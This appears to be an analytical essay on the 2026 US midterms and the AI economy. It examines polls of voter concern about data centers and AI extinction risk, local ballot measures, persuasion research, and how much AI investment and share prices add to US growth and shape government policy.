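ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) lists about 79,500 respondents for most questions and about half that for others. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. Both figures probably come from the same survey. Even if only half of the respondents answered the question about AI, the random error would be about half a percentage point.

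Voters could call several issues crucial or major, and according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, even more of them did so for government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than for AI. Few chose AI when they had to pick one issue. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in its post-election survey AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

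More people also choose an issue when a survey lists it. *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), by Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, reports an experiment that asked some Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. About 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Other Americans saw a list of those four problems and were told they could name a different one, and 60% chose one of the four. People tend to answer with what the interviewer has just mentioned, so a question that lists AI and lets voters call it a major factor will produce a much higher percentage than an open-ended question about what mattered most.

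Other polls before the election also found the economy or the cost of living among voters' top concerns. *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 48% of registered voters called the cost of living the top issue. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) put the economy, health care and the Iran war first. An AP-NORC survey placed the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). After the vote, about three-quarters of voters described the economy as not good or poor, according to ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026).

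Reason argues that the 3% is more impressive than it looks, because nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024, and many of the voters who named the cost of living in 2026 may have been thinking partly of the electricity that data centers use. This is a good argument, and it means that questions asking voters for a single top issue probably understate how much data centers mattered. It doesn't apply to extinction, which nobody would count as a cost-of-living issue.

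### What Americans fear about AI

When pollsters ask, many Americans say that AI might destroy humanity. In May 2023, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity's future. The share was higher among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 (70%) than among those who had voted for Joe Biden (60%). Roughly four in ten Americans told YouGov in 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. But this concern, too, is weaker when people have to compare AI with other dangers. In June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement that AI executives had just signed. When asked which of several dangers was most likely to wipe out humanity, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

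More people worry about jobs and electricity. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% were concerned about how much electricity it uses. Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), a poll of 1,800 registered voters publicized by a manufacturing lobby, found that voters feared for factory jobs. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported, from another AP-NORC survey, that concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the following year.

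In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew asked them to explain why in their own words, and the most common answer, given by 27% of them, was that AI would weaken people's abilities and relationships. That is a serious worry, but it is more like parents' concerns about phones than Amodei's warnings about losing control of AI.

Americans want AI companies to be careful. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Accepting slower development for the sake of safety therefore had support in both parties more than a year before the September alarm. That makes it a safe position for a politician, but not a way to beat an opponent who can take the same position.

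The parties' voters were also about equally uneasy about AI. Pew found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Their representatives were further apart only on data centers, so that was where a Democrat could show voters a difference between the parties. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

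Opposition to data centers seems to have risen before the alarm of September 2026, which suggests that the alarm did not transform public feeling about AI. In September 2025, 44% of Americans would have welcomed a data center nearby, according to a poll cited by Fortune (2025). Desjardins and Anderson, in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, reported that opposition rose from 49% to 61% by the summer of 2026. Gallup had found about seven in ten opposed in May, and EconoTimes gives 72% just before the election. The pollsters probably asked somewhat different questions, so small differences mean little. But opposition had clearly risen months before Coxon resigned, and it looks flat after his posts.

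A poll that asked the same people about extinction in August and again in October would be a better test, because fear of extinction could have grown while views of data centers did not change. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek panel that AI executives' public warnings about jobs and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. This is plausible, and it would make the executives partly responsible for a backlash against their own industry, which a marketing campaign would not normally aim for.

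### Forty-one local votes

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development, so that result may not have been a vote for data centers.

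These places are not a representative sample of the country, because local measures tend to reach the ballot where somebody has proposed a project and the neighbors are already angry about it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, warned against treating the results as a national mandate, since some areas want the development. Still, 40 out of 41 is a remarkable result, and Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that passed restrictions.

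The complaints were mostly local and practical. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) listed concerns shared across party lines: electricity rates, water use and doubts about how many jobs the buildings create. Desjardins and Anderson add noise and property values. Fortune (2025) reported similar complaints about household bills in the off-year elections of November 2025, ten months before people on X were discussing Coxon.

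In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would help companies spy on them. When he explained that data centers run services such as GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already seemed to work fine and asked why more data centers were needed. These concerns went beyond bills, but none were about extinction. Mamo heard from voters who "felt like the world was spinning faster" and out of their control, and from young union members in Michigan who feared spending years learning a trade that AI would then take over.

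The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether existential risk moved voters. The measures governed land and construction, and none of the complaints these observers recorded was about human extinction. Some people who fear superintelligence surely voted for restrictions, because a country that refuses to host data centers will train models more slowly. Brookings warned that a wave of moratoriums could threaten AI investment, which is what such voters would hope for. But their ballots look the same as those of people who voted for restrictions because cooling fans kept them awake.

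### What experiments can show

Polls show what people already think. To learn whether a message changes those views, researchers show it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with one that saw something else.

The best-known experimental study of this kind on AI is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in PNAS in 2025. They tested the common complaint, made by Bender and Hanna among others, that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a favorable result.

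Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no support for the complaint that catastrophic warnings distract from immediate harms. In all conditions, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read extinction warnings worried more about extinction, without worrying less about issues that might be more useful to a campaign. But they measured concern, not votes, shortly after people had read a few headlines. A candidate needs that concern to last until November, outweigh whatever else the voter cares about, and help one side more than the other.

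Political messages of any kind seldom change how people vote in a general election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. The ads moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

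Effects of this size are very hard to measure. To detect a difference of 0.7 points reliably in an evenly divided electorate, a simple experiment would need about 80,000 people in each group. Campaigns' own tests are much smaller. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on one testing platform, with a little over 500,000 respondents in total, or about 3,400 per experiment. Some ads did better than others, but common theories about what makes an ad persuasive did little to predict which. Campaigns can use tests like these to identify an ad that does unusually well or badly, but not to reliably distinguish two messages whose effects differ by half a point.

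This is a reason to be cautious about the campaign gossip from 2026. *Reason* notes that operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* just before the vote that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters, and that candidates had begun to drop the subject. Democrats who led their advertising with data centers also tended to do worse than those who didn't. That comparison wasn't randomized, and candidates in harder districts may have been more likely to choose the issue. *Reason* also suggests that so many Republicans had turned against data centers that the issue no longer separated the candidates. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though, according to Mamo, he had grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

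If data centers were a doubtful subject for an ad, extinction would have been a riskier one. Far fewer people could connect it to a problem in their own lives, and a candidate would have had to spend part of a 30-second ad explaining what superintelligence is.

### Did Republican voters follow Trump?

Voters often take their opinions from their party's leaders, which researchers call following a party cue. Trump has given Republican voters an unusually clear cue on AI. He was defending data centers by August (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*), and in September he called the opposition to AI and data centers a conspiracy.

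Republicans have followed Trump on other subjects even when he contradicted the party's usual position. In an early 2017 experiment, described in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked people about ten policies, telling some that Trump supported the liberal side and others that he supported the conservative side. On average, Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told was his. People who knew little about politics moved the most.

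Trump's cue doesn't seem to have been enough on data centers. Seven weeks after he denounced the opposition to them as a plot, CBS News exit polls found that most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area, even though they mostly voted for Republican candidates. Some might have opposed it more strongly without Trump's posts, but finding out would require an experiment that showed the posts to a random half of a group of Republicans.

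Trump's posts may have had a better chance of persuading Republicans that the extinction warnings were a hoax than that their electricity bills were. Homeowners can judge a bill or a building site for themselves, but most voters know the risk of extinction only from what others tell them. Barber and Pope's results suggest that a leader's word counts most in that situation.

Democrats' support for the warnings may also have put Republicans off. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and argued that Republicans became skeptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians who kept raising it. If AI follows that pattern, each statement by Harris or Obama made preventing extinction look more like a Democratic cause, which made it harder to win over the Republicans who had been at least as worried as Democrats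 in 2023.

### Which message would have won votes

A rough calculation shows how much salience matters. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district. Going by the Reuters/Ipsos figure, the cost of living is the top issue for 48% of them, or 144,000. A candidate who wins those voters by 55% to 45% gains a lead of 14,400 votes. Going by Cygnal's figure, AI is the top issue for 1%, or 3,000 people. A candidate who wins them by 80% to 20% gains a lead of 1,800. That counts all 3,000 as voters who care about extinction, though most probably care about data centers or jobs. With NBC's 3% for data centers, the same 80% to 20% margin gives a lead of 5,400.

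The calculation leaves out voters for whom AI was a second or third concern, and fewer than 1,800 votes can decide a close race. Candidates can also campaign on more than one issue. But the calculation explains why data centers were most useful for talking about prices. In South Carolina, for example, Annie Andrews's ads presented her Republican opponent as caring more about promoting the president's data center than about the cost of living, according to Newsweek. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

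It is harder to say how many votes the data center issue brought Democrats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), but Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicized the poll, had an interest in the result. CBS News reports that most opponents of local data centers voted for Democrats. But Democrats won about 54% of the overall vote, according to ABC's breakdown, so a majority of almost any large group would have voted for them. CBS News (2026) described the economy as central to the Republicans' defeat.

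Stone's theory was that fear of AI would bring out young voters, who lean Democratic. ABC's figures don't show a surge. People under 30 made up 11% of voters, compared with 12% in the networks' 2022 midterm exit poll. Differences in method could easily shift the share by a point in either direction, and if overall turnout rose, more young people may have voted without increasing their share. Voters under 30 chose Democrats by 72% to 25%, but Democrats gained among most groups in 2026. The young people Mamo met in Michigan were worried about their careers.

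A politician who wanted votes in the fall of 2026 therefore had good reason to attack data centers for raising electricity bills, some reason to talk about jobs, and little reason to talk about extinction. Surveys available by September showed prices ranking first and local opposition to data centers, though a strategist could still have misjudged the issue before the exit polls. Politicians could also have had other reasons to mention extinction, such as pleasing donors, getting on television during the biggest story of the month, or preparing for a 2028 presidential primary. Harris, Obama and Buttigieg, three of the Democrats whom Andrews accused of stoking the panic for votes, weren't running for anything that November.

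## How much do American growth and share prices depend on AI investment?

American share prices depend heavily on AI, but economic growth depends on it less than the most quoted figures suggest. Economists who subtract imported equipment find that AI investment directly supplied almost none of the growth in some recent quarters and about a third in others. Households whose shares have risen also spend more, which may add 0.4 percentage points to growth a year on top of that. People who accuse politicians of dismissing AI warnings to protect a boom are right that there is a boom, though much of the money goes to factories abroad and to the richest households.

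AI spending affects the economy in three main ways. Companies build data centers and fill them with equipment, which counts as investment in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. When AI companies' share prices rise, people who own the shares feel richer and spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. And AI companies borrow, which lets them invest more than they earn but exposes their lenders to losses if the investments fail.

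### How AI investment enters GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding household, business and government spending to exports, then subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the spending total includes goods made outside the United States, such as a server built in Mexico and bought by an American company.

Suppose that in a $30 trillion economy, companies spend $300 billion more on AI this year than last. That is 1% of GDP, so the investment adds 1 percentage point to growth. If 60% of the extra money goes to imported equipment, imports rise by $180 billion and subtract 0.6 points. The investment then directly adds a net 0.4 points, or $120 billion.

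AI investment adds to growth only when it rises from one year to the next. If companies spend the same amount next year as this year, it will add nothing to next year's growth, however large the amount. To keep adding 0.4 percentage points to growth, AI investment has to rise by about $300 billion every year.

Imports matter so much because American companies design most AI chips but Asian factories make them. Imported servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh found that AI-related products rose from 15% of all American imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

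### Why estimates for 2025 run from zero to 92%

The highest well-known estimate comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. He calculated, without subtracting imports, that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, and that without it the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*.

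In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Patro and Rubinton (2026) also counted research and data center construction, and estimated that AI investment accounted for 39% of growth. Gizmodo applies this figure to the third quarter of 2025, but it probably covers the first nine months. PeerLabs (2026) puts the study's estimate for 2025 at 0.97 percentage point, which is 39% of the 2.5% average growth that official figures then showed for those nine months. This was also a gross figure, and it exceeded the 0.81 point that similar investment contributed in 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom.

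Carpinelli and her colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted technology imports and got about 20% for the same nine months. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. His reason, quoted by Futurism, was that "most AI equipment is imported".

The $300 billion example can produce nearly all of these results. If the economy grows by 1%, a gross contribution of 1 point is 100% of growth. If it grows by 2.5%, the same contribution is 40% of growth, or 16% after subtracting imports that take 60% of the money. If imports take 90%, the share falls to 4%. Furman's 92% was high partly because the economy was growing slowly when he measured it. Later revisions raised growth for that half-year to about 2%, so his method would probably give a lower share today.

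None of these shares measures how much the economy would have grown without AI. Furman himself said that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley offers some evidence for this, noting that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026.

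Official statistics may also miss part of what AI adds. When an American company designs a chip and a foreign factory builds the server around it, much of the server's price may be the designer's profit. GDP subtracts the whole price of the imported server, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that statisticians may not fully record the American profit as an export. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated in September 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to true output since 2022, but that measured GDP included only $45 billion of it, according to Fortune (2025). Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* lists as a myth the idea that AI isn't a major contributor to growth.

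### The figures for 2026

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists, estimates how much spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers adds to growth after subtracting imports. The contribution varied widely from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, this spending added 0.75 percentage point to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 point after. The economy grew at a rate of only 0.2% that quarter, according to current figures, so the 0.14 point was more than half of growth. In the first quarter of 2026, the spending added 0.73 point after subtracting imports, about a third of the 2.1% growth rate. A politician who wanted a big percentage could quote the 2025 quarter, although AI spending added much less to growth then.

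Soto and colleagues warn that the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Their estimate counts all software and a lot of electrical equipment unrelated to data centers, but leaves out networking gear that data centers use. Knightley had to make similar choices when estimating AI investment's share of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The broadest definition, with no subtraction for imports, gave 50%. Counting only computers and software gave 44%, or 36% after subtracting net imports, and he settled on about a third.

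The most recent official figures cover July to September 2026. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, with investment in information-processing equipment rising at a 37.4% rate and housing investment falling at a 3.3% rate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). BEA then raised its growth estimate to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than it thought (BEA, 2026, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed part of that revision to the AI buildout.

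But the revision also raised imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added. This would put AI's direct net contribution close to zero in a quarter when the economy was growing fast. Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, most of which is American work. Some of the imported chips may also have been in warehouses still, in which case they would count as inventories. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), Chinn's co-blogger James Hamilton had named inventories as the big change from the previous quarter.

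AI services will contribute more to growth as the data centers open. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's use of an American data center counts as an export. Carpinelli and colleagues think such sales could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. So far households contribute little. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2% to 3% of them pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month.

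### Share prices and the wealth effect

The S&P 500 index weights about 500 large American companies by market value. By late 2025, seven companies that were spending heavily on AI or selling the chips for it (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) made up about a third of the index. If shares in all seven fell by 30%, the index would drop by about 10% even if no other share moved. Anyone whose retirement savings are in a fund that tracks the index therefore has a large bet on AI, even if they didn't intend to make one.

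AI companies account for an even larger share of the stock market's gains. According to Briefly, Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan calculated in 2025 that AI-related stocks had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns and 80% of its earnings growth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By August 2026 the index had risen about 90% since ChatGPT's release. If AI-related stocks still accounted for 75% of returns, all the other companies together contributed only about 22 percentage points of that rise.

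Most of these gains went to people who were already rich. According to a report published by ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, the richest tenth of American households own 85% of stocks. Knightley cites Federal Reserve data showing that the top 20% of households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth and the bottom 60% hold 15%.

Knightley also estimates how much extra spending the gains have caused. Households' financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. A 2025 Federal Reserve paper estimated that the top fifth of households spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends about 7.5 cents. Because the gains went mostly to the top, Knightley assumes an average of 1.5 cents. At that rate, the $33 trillion gain produces about $500 billion of extra spending over the whole period, or $144 billion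 a year, which is 0.44% of GDP.

Economists more often treat the 1.5 cents as extra spending in every later year, not as a single amount spread over several years. On that reading, households would now be spending $500 billion a year more than before, about 1.5% of GDP. But spending took three and a half years to reach that level, so the boost to growth would still be about 0.4 percentage points a year.

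That is probably too high for AI alone, since some of the $33 trillion came from new savings and from companies that have little to do with AI. If AI was responsible for three-quarters of that sum, the boost to growth would be about a third of a percentage point. This is close to the direct contribution of AI investment in a typical quarter, and it doesn't depend on Americans building anything. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* argues that the wealth effect matters even more than the question of imports. It estimates that investment and the wealth effect together add more than a percentage point to growth.

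### Borrowed money

The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion in 2025 on long-lived assets (capital expenditure), mainly data centers, chips and power supply. Forecasts reported in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, put their 2026 spending at roughly double that. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, expected big technology companies to spend at least $650 billion. These totals include spending abroad and on things other than AI. Only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment was servers and networking gear at the end of 2025, as Soto and colleagues note, and much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries.

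For most of the boom, the companies paid for this investment out of their earnings. Wells reports that their spending now exceeds their incoming cash, so they are borrowing. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025. Meta arranged $26 billion of debt for a $29 billion data center expansion. The borrowing doesn't add to GDP separately, because the servers it pays for already count as investment. But it lets the companies keep investing after their cash runs short, and lenders share the losses if the data centers don't earn enough.

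Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls.

Financing is circular when a supplier gives its customer the money to buy its products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the AI company looks well funded, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet. Real deals are less direct. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 while OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, and Amazon has invested in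 Anthropic, one of its cloud customers. Such deals are fine if the AI company later earns enough from its own customers, but if it doesn't, the investor loses both its stake and a major customer.

### Few jobs for the money

AI investment has created fewer jobs than its size suggests. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its previous trend, or about 0.2% of the country's payroll jobs, as *Fortune* reported in December 2026. The building needs more American labor than any other part of a data center, but it costs much less than the computers inside. In July 2025 companies were spending about $41 billion a year on data center construction, less than 5% of private construction outside housing, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

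The job market was weak in November 2026 even though AI investment was still booming. Payrolls shrank by 6,000, although unemployment was only 4.0%. Knightley cites a report by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which companies blamed AI for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total. The firm cautions that blaming AI can please investors, so the true number may be lower.

### Is it a bubble?

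In a bubble, buyers pay more for shares than the companies' future profits can justify, usually because they expect to sell at a higher price. In *What the AI Bubble Means for the Economy*, Baker argues that this is happening with AI. Share prices are at record highs relative to earnings by most measures, and he says that huge, established companies such as Microsoft are selling at multiples that might make sense for a start-up. Unlike a start-up, a company worth trillions of dollars can't grow a hundredfold.

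The companies' spending plans also assume extraordinary growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* says the five big spenders "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately". Working backward from their investment through 2027, the paper finds that the spending makes sense if they expect a boom to raise AI-sector productivity by a factor of about 2.7.

Even the profits that companies already report may overstate how well the industry is doing. If a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips, the chipmaker records the whole sale at once, but the cloud company spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. If it expects to use them for six years, it records $10 billion a year. If better chips make them obsolete after three years, the true cost was $20 billion a year and the cloud company has been overstating its profits. While purchases keep rising, the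 two companies' combined profits look high. When purchases stop, the chipmaker loses those sales, but the cloud company still has years of costs to record.

The best evidence against a bubble is that data centers are full and customers pay a lot to use them. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of installing a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building and cooling. Cloud companies charged between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one out and spent about $0.2 million a year running it. At those prices, a fully used rack pays for itself in less than nine months, so it hardly matters if it is obsolete in three years. Companies can also use older chips for less demanding work. The three largest cloud businesses took in about $350 billion over four quarters, though most of that probably came from ordinary computing rather than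 AI.

However, these were list prices, and large customers negotiate discounts. If competition cut the lower rent by 70%, the rack would take two and a half years to pay for itself. Many of the biggest renters are AI companies that pay partly with investors' money, so the high rents show that these companies want computing power, but not that the people and businesses who use AI will eventually pay enough to cover its cost.

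Whether they will depends largely on how much AI helps them. Wells describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 89% of whom reported no effect on productivity. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this is normal for an important new technology, because companies have to reorganize their work around it first. He estimates that they spend $9 or $10 on such changes for every $1 on equipment. He thinks the payoff has begun. American productivity rose 2.2% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Models have improved a great deal since the survey came out in early 2026, so it may already understate the benefits.

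The evidence that AI is useful is stronger than the evidence that AI companies' shares are worth their price. Investors can be right about a technology and still lose most of their money. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% after the dot-com boom, though online shopping later succeeded as its enthusiasts had predicted. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has called the AI boom an "industrial bubble", meaning that some investors will lose money but everyone else will keep the computing power. That description fits fiber-optic cable, which lasted for decades after the companies that laid it went bankrupt, better than it fits AI chips, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

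### What a fall would do

Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, has estimated that if a crash in AI shares cost households $10 trillion and they cut their spending by 2 cents for every dollar lost, consumption would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. He thinks this would be a heavy drag but probably not enough to push a healthy economy into recession. The 2008 crash did more damage because half of the lost wealth was in housing, and people cut their spending at least twice as much for each dollar lost on their homes. He also saw less fragile borrowing behind AI than behind the housing bubble.

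A fall in investment would come on top of that. The table assumes a $30 trillion economy that would otherwise grow by 2.2%, its pace in the second quarter of 2026, and AI investment that would otherwise rise by $300 billion. It also assumes that 60% of any change in AI investment is a change in imports. In the two worse cases, AI investment instead falls by $200 billion and shares lose $10 trillion. The last row adds knock-on losses equal to half the direct ones, as laid-off workers spend less and lenders become cautious. The job figures assume a labor force of 170 million and use Okun's law, a rule of thumb that unemployment rises by about half a percentage point for each 1% of output lost.

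| What happens | Output lost | Growth that year | Extra unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment stops rising | $120 billion (0.4%) | 1.8% | 340,000 |
| AI investment falls and shares crash | $400 billion (1.3%) | 0.9% | 1.1 million |
| The same, with knock-on losses | $600 billion (2.0%) | 0.2% | 1.7 million |

Even in the worst of these cases, the economy would narrowly avoid shrinking, partly because most of the canceled orders would have gone to foreign factories. The knock-on losses are the most uncertain part. Wells says investors who need cash might have to sell other assets, which would spread the damage to pension funds, insurance companies and firms that have nothing to do with AI. If the knock-on losses equaled the direct ones, the economy would shrink by about 0.5%.

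Spending may also be more sensitive to share prices than Bivens assumes. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculated in August that growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if inflation-adjusted household wealth stayed flat in 2026. A 7% drop in the S&P 500 between June and December would have been enough to keep wealth flat.

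In most downturns the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates, which would help housing and the other industries that Furman thinks the boom has held back. The Fed would have had less freedom to cut rates in late 2026, because annual inflation was 3.8% in October, well above its 2% target. Brown also thought the strong growth figures might give the Fed more room to raise rates.

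## How do the economic stakes shape government policy on AI?

The AI boom gives American leaders a strong reason to avoid rules that might slow it, and Trump administration officials have said so openly. The economic stakes explain the administration's faster permits and its campaign against state AI laws fairly well, but not why the government bought a tenth of Intel or agreed to sell advanced chips to China, which the administration says America has to beat.

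### The political price of slowing down

Voters tend to judge presidents by the economy, especially its recent performance. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that income growth shortly before a presidential election helps the president's party much more than growth earlier in the term. AI investment and rising AI shares both add to growth, though by less than the most quoted figures. A rule that slowed AI could therefore hurt a president at the next election.

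The rule's benefits would be harder to see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage.

A president who opposes a strict rule on AI may still believe the extinction warnings, because voters would notice the rule's economic effects more than its safety benefits. Suppose the president thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over the period, and that the rule would halve it. In the two years before the next election, the rule would cut the chance from about 2% to 1%. It might also take a few tenths of a percentage point off growth each year. Voters would notice the slower growth, but they couldn't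 tell whether the rule had prevented a catastrophe.

Democrats have the same incentive. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he noted that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. President Biden, in his last week in office, told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land for giant AI data centers. More than 30 states, under governors of both parties, have given data centers tax breaks.

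Judging by the midterms, voters may not give leaders much credit for this kind of growth. The economy grew fast over the summer of 2026, but most voters still rated it poorly and Republicans lost heavily. Even so, politicians act on what they expect voters to do, and they may expect a recession to lose them more votes than a boom wins.

### What officials say about AI and the economy

On November 24, 2025, Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI-related investment had accounted for about half of economic growth in the first half of the year. He said a reversal would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added, according to Asianet Newsable.

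By May 2026 Sacks had left that job and was making a stronger claim. "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is," he wrote, as reported by Fortune (2026). He said AI had supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter and that stopping its progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Federal Reserve economists later subtracted imports and put the share at about a third.

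Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more interested in what AI might do for inflation. In June he compared the present to the 1990s, when Alan Greenspan ran the Federal Reserve and rising productivity let the economy grow quickly without pushing up prices. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Says U.S. Can Achieve 3% GDP Growth* (Richmond, 2026) reports that he thought AI and energy exports could have the same effect now. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had gone further in January, comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026).

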